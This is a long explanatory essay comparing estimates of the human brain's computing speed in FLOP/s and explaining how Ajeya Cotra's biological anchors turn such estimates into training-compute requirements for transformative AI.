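The seven-layer network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed one, the total would be 2e21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range. That is probably too high even if each neuron in the cortex does need one, because about 50 billion of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex gives 3e20 FLOP/s. Still, if each of its 1,278 synapses receives one spike per second, the network uses about 16 million FLOP per spike, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100.

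How much this matters depends on how exactly a model has to imitate a neuron. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of computation in dendrites, contrasts the study with earlier work that tried to reproduce only a neuron's average firing rate. Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that two layers of simple units were enough for that, explaining 94% of the variation in their test, compared with 82% for a single layer. If the brain's tasks depend mostly on firing rates, the seven-layer network reproduces a lot of unnecessary detail.

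Neuroscientists disagree about when the exact timing of spikes matters. It clearly does in some places, such as an owl's hearing system, where neurons respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. But a brain that depended on the exact timing of every spike would be fragile. In one large simulation, disturbing a single spike reorganised the firing of the whole network within half a second, yet real brains cope with constant noise. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many places but not everywhere.

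The researchers call the size of their network an upper limit and expect that a smaller one may exist. Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, also reproduced the effects of NMDA receptors, but with a different kind of network that has a memory for earlier inputs. The computation needed to imitate a neuron therefore depends partly on the type of network used.

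Even the smallest possible imitation of a neuron would not measure what the neuron contributes to the brain's tasks. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and his co-authors proposed a direct test: teaching a living neuron something their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If that succeeded, the case for very high estimates of the brain's speed would be much stronger. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron would learn such a task.

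Newer results have strengthened the finding that neurons are hard to imitate. Shapira and colleagues report that networks of a fixed width predicted human upper-layer neurons less accurately than rat ones at every depth tested. Segev and London co-wrote the review, and Beniaguev worked on the comparison, so it is not independent confirmation. The comparison again concerns detailed computer models of neurons, and its accuracy scores can't be converted into FLOP/s. But it makes it harder to argue that using rat neurons overstated the complexity of human ones.

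### Reasons for a lower figure

Counting parts can greatly overstate a machine's computing speed. Suppose someone applied the mechanistic method to a V100 graphics processor without understanding how the chip works. It has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second, so allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip's real limit is about 1e14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less, because many transistors must work together to perform one FLOP. Neurons may likewise do useful work only in groups.

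Single neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by using many of them to represent the same quantity. Experiments suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can be described by only about ten independent variables. A digital computer doesn't have to compensate for unreliable parts, so it might be able to work with the ten variables directly. How much computation this would save is uncertain, because laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, which may not draw on everything their neurons can do.

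Some brain models already average over far more neurons. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes models in which each equation covers hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. These run on an ordinary desktop computer and have helped researchers understand how activity spreads through the brain. Helping with that is much less demanding than performing the brain's tasks, so these models don't show that a desktop computer would be enough for those tasks.

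Evolution was also limited to slow, unreliable cells, a small energy supply and a small volume, and it could never start from scratch. Engineers might achieve the same results with less computation. Leaving out whole parts of the brain would reduce the estimate by less. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly had only mild intellectual impairments. But excluding it would cut the neuron count only fivefold, and the synapse count probably by less, and some tasks, such as calligraphy, may well depend on the cerebellum.

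Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than the reasons for a higher one, partly because low answers to his question are easier to support. A single efficient design would show that a given speed is enough, whereas showing that more is necessary means ruling out every design that needs less computation. The V100 example is weaker than it looks. It shows that counting parts can give a badly wrong estimate when nobody knows how the machine works, but a model made without that knowledge can also leave out something essential and give an estimate that is too low.

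### Emulating a whole brain

A simulation of the brain itself can cost far more than matching its abilities. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the speed needed for whole-brain emulation, a simulation that reproduces the workings of a brain, at several levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures:

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
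| Spiking neurons | 1e18 |
| Metabolism, the chemistry inside cells | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

The estimates rise by 28 orders of magnitude from top to bottom, so the estimated speed depends almost entirely on the level of detail. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants mostly placed the necessary level between spiking neurons and metabolism. The estimates for those levels are at least ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. However, the participants were not a typical sample of neuroscientists, and they were asking what it takes to copy a brain.

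Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons is higher than Carlsmith's mainly because they allowed for updates at every millisecond step, while he counts only the spikes that arrive. Their figure may be too low by their own method. Updating 1e15 synapses 1,000 times a second at 10 FLOP per update, the inputs they seem to use elsewhere, would take 1e19 FLOP/s.

### Carlsmith's overall judgement

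Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running at 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain with suitable software, though he leaves a substantial chance that more is needed. He puts the probability that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He draws on four methods for these judgements and gives the mechanistic one the most weight.

The probabilities are personal estimates by a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts and warns that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures. Much of the experts' disagreement was about the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had worked and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the complexity of real cells and wanted evidence that any of it could safely be left out. Existing experiments can't show which side is right. Researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of the worm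 *C. elegans* by 1986, but in 2020 there was still no simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of conditions, and a lack of computing power does not seem to have been the main reason.

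## Do other methods give the same speed for the brain?

Counting synapses and spikes gives an estimate of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, but this estimate depends on which details of a neuron matter. Carlsmith therefore compares it with three other methods. The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do. The limit method starts from the brain's energy use, and the communication method starts from the speed at which the brain moves signals. Their results range from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s, and only some of them overlap with the first estimate.

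### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's scaling from the retina to the brain is an early example of the functional method. His estimate of 1e9 calculations per second for the retina covered only detecting edges and movement. But the retina also adapts to changing light, anticipates where a moving object will be, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps.

More recent models predict the spikes that the retina's ganglion cells send along the optic nerve. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural images. Its predictions correlated with the recordings at more than 0.7, close to the limit of 0.8 set by the cells' own variability. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues captured about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. Carlsmith estimates that simulating a human retina, with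 its million ganglion cells, would take 1e13 FLOP/s with the salamander model and 1e14 with the primate one.

The 1e13 FLOP/s figure for the retina depends on how many cells share a network. The salamander network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s whether it predicts one cell or many, because most of the computation is image processing. Carlsmith divides that among 2,500 cells, which gives about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. A typical experiment covers only 5 to 15 cells, and dividing among ten would raise the retina figure to 2e15 FLOP/s.

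The next step is to multiply by the size of the brain relative to the retina, and the ratio depends on what one measures:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From the salamander model | From the primate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3–1e4 | 1e12–1e13 | 1e16–1e17 | 1e17–1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3–1e5 | 4e12–1e14 | 4e16–1e18 | 4e17–1e19 |
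| Synapses | 1e5–1e6 | 1e14–1e15 | 1e18–1e19 | 1e19–1e20 |

Each row assumes that a neuron, a gram or a synapse does as much computing elsewhere in the brain as it does in the retina. The retina has about 1e8 signalling cells and about 1e9 synapses, or roughly ten synapses per cell, while the brain has thousands per neuron. If most of the computing happens at synapses, scaling by neurons gives a figure about a hundred times too low. The ratio by mass is also uncertain, because published weights for the retina range from 0.02 to 0.4 grams.

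Moravec suspected that evolution had packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much for survival. But the retina changes less with experience and has fewer feedback connections, which could mean that other tissue needs more computation.

The network models also probably use more arithmetic than the retina's job requires. The salamander network takes 2e10 FLOP/s to process black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a network that recognises objects in colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, needs half as much at ten images per second, even though it must detect edges and do much more. Sarpeshkar counted one operation per synapse twelve times a second and got a lower figure for the retina, at least 1e10 FLOP/s.

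### Image recognition and the visual cortex

EfficientNet-B2 also provides a comparison with the visual cortex, the part of the cortex that processes signals from the eyes. The network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category is among its five best guesses for 95% of the photographs, which is about as accurate as a person. It uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the network would need about 1e10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

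To get from there to an estimate for the whole brain, Carlsmith has to guess two numbers. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes on comparable work. The other is how much more compute the network would need to recognise objects as well as people do. People know far more than 1,000 categories, and image classifiers lost 40–45% of their performance on a more varied set of everyday photographs.

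| Case | Share of visual cortex | Increase in compute | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 1e13–1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 1e15–1e16 |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 times | 3e16–3e17 |

In the middle case, the enlarged network runs at 1e12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has roughly 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of its capacity is 0.01–0.1% of the brain's. Dividing 1e12 by those shares gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

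The tenfold increase allows for the finer detail the eye sends to the brain. The 100-fold increase matches a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith admits that he pulled the figure of 1,000 "out of thin air". Choosing a different task can change the estimate as much. A network that also locates each object uses 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2.

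Estimating the share of the cortex is the weakest step. Cadena and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained to recognise images could explain about half of the predictable variation in how neurons fire in monkeys' V1, the first area of the visual cortex. But the images explained only about 28% of the total variation in roughly half of the neurons, and less than 15% in the rest. Carlsmith multiplies these figures to get at least 7% for V1, but how well a network predicts firing doesn't measure what share of the computation it performs. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces, which may have no sensible answer.

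Carlsmith takes the result as weak evidence that his main range is not much too low. If the brain needed much more than 1e17 FLOP/s, a network that recognises objects fairly well would be doing a tiny fraction of the computation of even a small piece of V1. Eric Drexler's 2019 estimates from other tasks are lower still, at 1e12 FLOP/s from speech recognition and 1e13 from translation. They also depend on guessing what share of the brain each task uses.

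### The energy needed to erase a bit

Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, sets a minimum for the energy a computer gives off as heat when it erases information:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and erasing it means leaving no record of which it was. This reduces the number of states the computer could be in, which lowers its entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must absorb enough heat to gain at least as much entropy as the computer loses.

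At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7e21 bits per second. Up to 40% of its energy may go on upkeep instead of signalling, but that would lower the limit by less than half.

An ordinary 8-bit addition or multiplication turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the computer saves one of the inputs. Dividing 7e21 bit erasures per second by 8 gives about 9e20, which Carlsmith rounds to 1e21 FLOP/s. Today's digital circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps, about 500 for each 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the ceiling to about 1e19 FLOP/s.

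This calculation gives the maximum speed of an ideal computer running on the brain's power, but real computers are far less efficient. A V100 graphics processor uses 300 watts to perform 1e14 FLOP/s, so each operation takes about a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support only 7e12 FLOP/s. The brain's power is therefore compatible with any speed from below 1e13 to about 1e21 FLOP/s, depending on how close the brain's efficiency is to the physical limit.

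Even the ceiling depends on further assumptions, because the brain may not perform ordinary FLOP. In principle, a computer can do any calculation reversibly, erasing almost nothing, if it keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. Carlsmith therefore needs to assume that the smallest useful operation in the brain uses at least as much energy as erasing one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation. These assumptions give a ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s.

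The evidence for the energy assumption is strong. One spike in the cortex uses more than a billion times the minimum. Even a single molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, releases about 36 times the minimum, and the brain uses at most about 2e20 of these per second. If every useful operation took at least one molecule, the ceiling would fall to 2e20. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten per operation, which would lower it to 2e19.

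A reversible computer would also have to waste almost no energy, while the brain is warm and noisy and relies on diffusion, which is irreversible. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, thinks some of the brain's processes could be nearly reversible but sees no general sign that biology works this way.

It is harder to test whether one FLOP per operation is enough. The ceiling is also so high that it excludes very little. Carlsmith roughly estimates that replacing every neuron with the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and his co-authors trained would take 1e21 FLOP/s, about the same as the 8-bit ceiling.

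### How fast the brain moves signals

The communication method measures how fast a system moves data instead of how fast it does arithmetic. The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link between two points in a network. Graph500 ranks computers by how fast they search a huge random network link by link. Following a link takes little arithmetic, but the next point may be stored anywhere in the machine, so the score depends mainly on how fast the machine can move data.

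*Brain performance in TEPS*, a 2015 report by the research group AI Impacts, estimates the brain's speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It treats neurons as points in a graph and synapses as edges, and counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversal. Multiplying 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS. Sequoia, the fastest computer on the November 2014 Graph 500 list, reached 2.3e13 TEPS, just inside that range. In November 2025 NVIDIA announced 4.1e14 TEPS on 8,192 H100 GPUs, near the top of the range.

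The cost of matching the brain has fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected. It estimated the cost at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour and forecast a drop to less than $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, assuming that TEPS per dollar grows tenfold every four years. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the record-setting cluster costs about $16,000 an hour, and matching the brain would cost $720 to $26,000 an hour. The cost has therefore fallen by a factor of only about 6.5 in a decade, although the fastest machine may not be the cheapest per TEPS.

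Turning TEPS into FLOP/s is the weakest step. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would run at 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. But the ratio depends on how engineers build computers, so the brain estimate changes with the hardware. At their 16-bit peak, the H100s in the 2025 record had about 20,000 FLOP/s per TEPS, which would put the brain at 4e17 to 1e19 FLOP/s. Part of the increase comes from the number format, since supercomputer rankings use slower 64-bit arithmetic.

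Christiano suggested comparing the brain with a single chip, the V100. By his rough estimate, the brain moves 1e11 bytes per second over short distances and 1e9 over long ones. A V100 moves 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3e11 to other chips. If the V100 is better at communication, perhaps it is also at least as good at arithmetic, which would put the brain at 1e14 FLOP/s or less. Comparing memory instead gives a much higher estimate. If each synapse stores about a byte, matching the brain's memory takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together run at 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s.

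### Ample arithmetic, too little memory

A computer with enough FLOP/s to match a brain may still lack the memory capacity or bandwidth to run the software. For example, a simple brain model with 3e14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second at each, and one operation per spike needs about 1e14 FLOP/s, the peak speed of one V100. But the chip also has to fetch the synapse's weight from memory for every spike. At one byte per weight, that takes 1e14 bytes per second, a hundred times a V100's memory bandwidth. Storing the weights would take about 10,000 V100s, and almost all of their arithmetic capacity would go unused.

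Memory has limited real simulations too. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the spiking neuron model, ran a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all its synaptic weights. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

A computer's speed can fall sharply when a task needs more data for each operation. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists China's LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in June 2026, at 2.2e18 FLOP/s on the standard test, which mostly measures arithmetic, but at only 2.2e16 on HPCG, which depends much more on moving data. A machine that reaches Carlsmith's figure in FLOP/s may therefore still be too slow to match the brain.

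### How independent are the methods?

| Method | FLOP/s | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Counting synapses and spikes | 1e13–1e17 | A speed that is enough, if the model keeps every detail that matters |
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 1e12–1e15 | A rough cost for a few visual operations; the rest is extrapolation |
| Network models of the retina, scaled up | 1e16–1e20 | A speed that predicts the retina's spikes fairly well, though less may do |
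| Image recognition and visual cortex | 1e13–3e17 | Weak evidence that the range from synapses and spikes is not far too low |
| Landauer's principle | 1e19–7e21 | A ceiling, if one FLOP can replace each of the brain's smallest operations |
| TEPS, converted at the supercomputer ratio | 1e16–3e17 | The signal traffic a simulation must handle; the FLOP/s figure is an analogy |
| Data movement compared with a V100 | 1e14 or less | A starting guess if nothing else is known |

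AI Impacts calls its measure "a relatively independent complement" to estimates of the brain's computation. The measure doesn't depend on how much arithmetic a spike requires, but its figure for the brain is the number of synapses multiplied by the rate of spikes, and Carlsmith's main calculation starts the same way. If neurons fire ten times as often as assumed, both results rise tenfold. The overlap between their ranges is therefore weak confirmation.

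The limit method and Carlsmith's firing rates both rest partly on the brain's energy supply. More importantly, the method's ceiling of 1e21 FLOP/s is 10,000 times the top of his main range, so almost any estimate would have fallen below it.

The high estimates are not fully independent of each other either. The estimates based on the retina and on a single neuron both rely on large networks trained to predict spikes closely. If such networks tend to be larger than the task requires, both estimates are too high for the same reason.

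The method based on image recognition comes closest to an independent check, because it starts from what a working system can do. But its results span more than four orders of magnitude, and someone who already knew the range estimated from synapses and spikes could easily choose a share of the cortex that gives a result within that range.

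## How does a speed for the brain become a training requirement?

The simplest method is to multiply the brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow from a baby to peak productivity, which Ajeya Cotra puts at about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 1e24 FLOP in that time. This is only about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II. If one lifetime of computation were enough, several companies could already have paid for it in 2020.

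In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) treats the lifetime as one of six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that serve as guesses at what training transformative AI (TAI) requires. She counts AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25. She asks how much compute it would take to train a single model that could do this, using the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work.

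| Anchor | Starting point | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain, with data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with data points of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
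| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with data points of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is roughly right. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any of the anchors implies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the whole method, but most of Cotra's critics accept the framework and dispute the weights.

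### From the brain's speed to a training run

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight and share one formula:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second. D is the number of data points the model needs, and H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the length of each data point in subjective seconds.

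Cotra begins with a brain speed of 1e15 FLOP/s and sets F ten times higher, at 1e16. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she explained that things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes, take more resources to make and resolve less detail. She estimates that a machine-learning model would be about two orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. But a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, which she thinks lowers the requirement by about one order of magnitude.

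Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and a model working at a human pace would need to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. She bases that rate on how often spikes arrive at a synapse, on speech at about 2.5 words per second and on reaction times of about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, above the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, because researchers would try to keep the number of parameters down. Dividing 1e16 FLOP per second by 30 gives about 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

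Larger models need more data. In a worked example, Cotra uses the rule D = 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. With 3e14 parameters, D comes to about 6.5e14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. The middle of the short-horizon range is 32 seconds, so the total is:

1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

This training requirement is 200 million times the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime. The larger model accounts for a factor of ten, and the data accounts for the rest. At 32 seconds each, 6.5e14 data points amount to about 660 million years of experience, compared with the 32 years used for the human lifetime.

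The same calculation gives 2e35 FLOP for a horizon of 8.8 hours, the middle of the medium range, and 2e38 FLOP for one year, the middle of the long range. Cotra uses ranges instead of single values for most of the inputs, and her medians are lower. They also seem to be loosely rounded. The three anchors differ only in their horizons, each a thousand times longer than the last, so each median should also be a thousand times the last. In her report the factor is about 3,000, and in Epoch AI's 2022 summary of it, which gives medians of 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37, the factor is about 300. Medians near 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would be consistent with both sets. The summary also swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, giving 15% to the short and 20% to the long.

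### Why a tenfold error becomes 63-fold

An error in the brain's speed enters the neural-network calculation twice. If the true speed is ten times higher, the model uses ten times as much compute per second. It also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many data points. Multiplying the two gives 63. In symbols, P is proportional to F, so:

training compute ∝ F × P^0.8 ∝ F × F^0.8 = F^1.8

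Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, extends a hundredfold on either side of 1e15. Because the training requirement grows as the 1.8 power of speed, a hundredfold change in speed changes the requirement about 4,000-fold, and the full range spans a factor of about 16 million. If data had to grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, the power would be 2 and the full range would span a factor of 100 million.

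The other anchors are less sensitive to the brain's speed. The lifetime anchor is proportional to it, and so is the genome anchor, because the size of the genome fixes the number of parameters. The evolution anchor starts from the nervous systems of worms. An error in the brain's estimated speed changes this anchor only if it concerns something worms and people share, such as how many operations a spike requires, and then only in proportion.

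Cotra told Filan that the brain's speed is the most important number in her model, followed by horizon length, but in her report she calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her horizons range from one second to 1e9 seconds, which changes the training requirement by nine orders of magnitude, compared with just over seven for Carlsmith's range of brain speeds.

### How long is one data point?

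Cotra defines the effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project calls this the first discussion of horizons for AI that it knows of. Researchers now also use the idea of a horizon to describe how long a task a model can complete.

A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback after each word, so its horizon can be about one word. A program that plays a ten-minute game and gets feedback only on whether it won has a horizon of ten minutes. For an animal under natural selection, the horizon is the years it takes to grow up and reproduce, or fail to. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, H, because the model has to run for the whole of each data point.

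Noisy feedback also raises the amount of data a model needs, but Cotra treats it separately. An image classifier that got feedback on only half of its guesses would need more images, but it could still process them all at the same time. A model that has to act for an hour before anyone can judge the result has to run for the whole hour. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would stay the same, because horizons were already getting longer. Programs that played Atari games in 2015 took account of roughly the next seven seconds, while those that played the strategy games StarCraft and Dota around 2020 looked minutes ahead.

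Cotra argues for a long horizon partly because people learn new skills from far less experience than models do. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new jobs or fields of research about as efficiently as people do, and she doubts that researchers could write such a learning method by hand. Training would have to find it, a process known as meta-learning. Natural selection probably shaped the human ability to learn over many generations, each lasting months or years. She therefore uses that length of time as a first guess at how long it takes to tell which of two similar models learns better.

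Several things could shorten the horizon:

- People can reward steps that usually lead to good results, or give the model examples to imitate, without waiting for the final outcome.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together.
- Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones, as the rules of arithmetic do to larger numbers.
- The long-term part of a task may be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's Dota program beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes in a much longer game, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

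Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. As an illustration, Cotra assumes that a fixed share of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of what remains goes to skills with horizons ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, which makes the training requirement 150,000 times as large. Nobody has a measurement that would show which share is closer to the truth.

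In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander regards a horizon of seconds as ruled out by results since 2020. He cites METR, an organisation that measures the tasks AI models can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Models have moved past tasks that take seconds to tasks that take hours, and are close to a full day, yet transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander also thinks horizons of years are unlikely to be necessary, since most projects can be split into parts that take less than a year.

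But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of a data point in training. If models learn mostly from next-word prediction and short exercises but can then do much longer tasks that take hours, skills have carried over from short horizons to longer ones. Cotra thought this was one way the short-horizon anchor might turn out to be right. The results are evidence against very short tasks being transformative, but not against training on short data points, which they may even favour.

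Long horizons also affect how long training would take. Filan pointed out that a run of 1e30 FLOP on a computer performing 1e20 FLOP/s would last 1e10 seconds, or more than 300 years. More chips would shorten this, and Cotra replied that developers can process a lot of data in parallel, for example covering 100 million data points in 1,000 steps of 100,000 each. But if each data point lasts a subjective year, those 1,000 steps still take 1,000 subjective years, so the model would have to run 1,000 times faster than a person to finish in one year. Cotra expected parallel training to work for short and medium horizons and was unsure about longer ones.

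### Why the lifetime anchor is 1e28 and not 1e24

Cotra raises the lifetime figure from 1e24 to 1e28 FLOP in two steps. The first is a factor of about 1,000, which she calls somewhat arbitrary, and which brings the median to 1e27. She gives four reasons for it:

- Existing models need much more data than a person encounters. GPT-3's training text came to about 100 lifetimes of reading, AlphaStar's training to 10,000 lifetimes of play, and neither model was transformative.
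- A model ten times the size of the brain would cost about 100 times as much to train, because it would also need more data.
- Building an artificial version of something in nature tends to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as nature uses to produce the original. Running it tends to take only 10 to 1,000 times as much. Cotra thinks that training resembles building.
- Babies may start with knowledge that evolution supplied, for instance about faces, objects and language, which a model would have to acquire first.

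The second step uses the fact that nobody had yet trained a transformative model. AlphaStar cost about $1 million, and companies could have afforded far more if they had expected a large profit. Cotra therefore rules out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the upper end. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moves its median to 1e28 FLOP. It removes about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and hardly affects the others.

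Even after the increase, the lifetime anchor is hard to reconcile with how neural networks learn. Under the data rule above, a model with 3e14 parameters would need about 6e30 FLOP even if each data point lasted only one second. 1e28 FLOP would be enough only if a much smaller model, running at perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s, were sufficient, or if a large model could learn from far less data than the trends suggest. Cotra thinks both are unlikely, so she gives the anchor a weight of 5%.

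### Byrnes's case for the lifetime anchor

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that Cotra's reasons fail if the brain learns by a method fundamentally different from that of deep neural networks. He assumes that nobody understands this method yet but that researchers will eventually work it out. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions, but he wants to know what would follow from them.

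On those assumptions, the data requirements of GPT-3 and AlphaStar are irrelevant, because a program that learned as the brain does would need about as much experience as a person. The absence of a transformative model also proves little, because companies can't spend money on an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Byrnes thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is already a figure for a computer doing the brain's work. Byrnes calculates that a machine of that speed would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, if it were as efficient as supercomputers that performed about 5e9 FLOP per joule. Multiplying by another 1,000 because artificial things tend to be inefficient would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense because the 200 kilowatts already include the inefficiency of real machines.

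Byrnes expects the factor to be well below one, because imitating neurons one by one is a roundabout way to run whatever algorithm they carry out. For example, a single line of code that calculates a sine wave can replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. He gives a probability of more than 25% that training would cost less than $10 million and that developers could have the method working on an industrial scale within ten years of understanding it.

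The factor of 1,000 is double counting only if engineers have found an algorithm as good as the brain's, as Byrnes assumes. Carlsmith's figure is the speed a computer needs if it has suitable software, while Cotra's increase allows for software that learns less efficiently than the brain. If Byrnes is right, the same objection applies to the neural-network anchors. Without the penalty for inefficiency, Cotra's reasoning would give a model a tenth as fast as the brain instead of ten times as fast. Because the training requirement scales with the model's speed to the power of 1.8, it would fall about 4,000-fold.

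Byrnes and Cotra are also answering different questions. Cotra asks how much compute training would have required with the algorithms of 2020, while Byrnes asks how much it would require after a discovery that nobody had made by then. His argument is a good reason to give more weight to a low-compute route in later years. But we can't use it to date that route, because the date depends on when someone makes the discovery, and we can't predict that from trends in compute.

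### The genome as a parameter count

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 7.5e8 bytes, far less than it would take to list the strengths of the brain's synapses. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, not among all possible brains. Cotra bases her genome anchor on the supposition that researchers could do something similar, with a model that has one parameter for each byte of the genome but still runs at 1e16 FLOP/s. She assumes that each data point lasts between one and 32 years, because the model would have to learn an ability that evolution took generations to select for. Having fewer parameters lowers the median training requirement to 3e33 FLOP, from 1e38 for the long-horizon network.

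Such a model would be very unusual, because each parameter would take part in more than ten million operations per second, compared with at most about 1,000 in ordinary networks. One way to build it would be to train a small network that sets the parameters of a large one. Filan mentioned HyperNEAT, which does this by simulated evolution, but said it doesn't seem to work very well.

On the reading Cotra finds more plausible, an ordinary large network might need long data points only for the small part of its knowledge that evolution had to encode in the genome, and could learn the rest from short ones. The genome would then limit the number of long data points but not determine the network's design.

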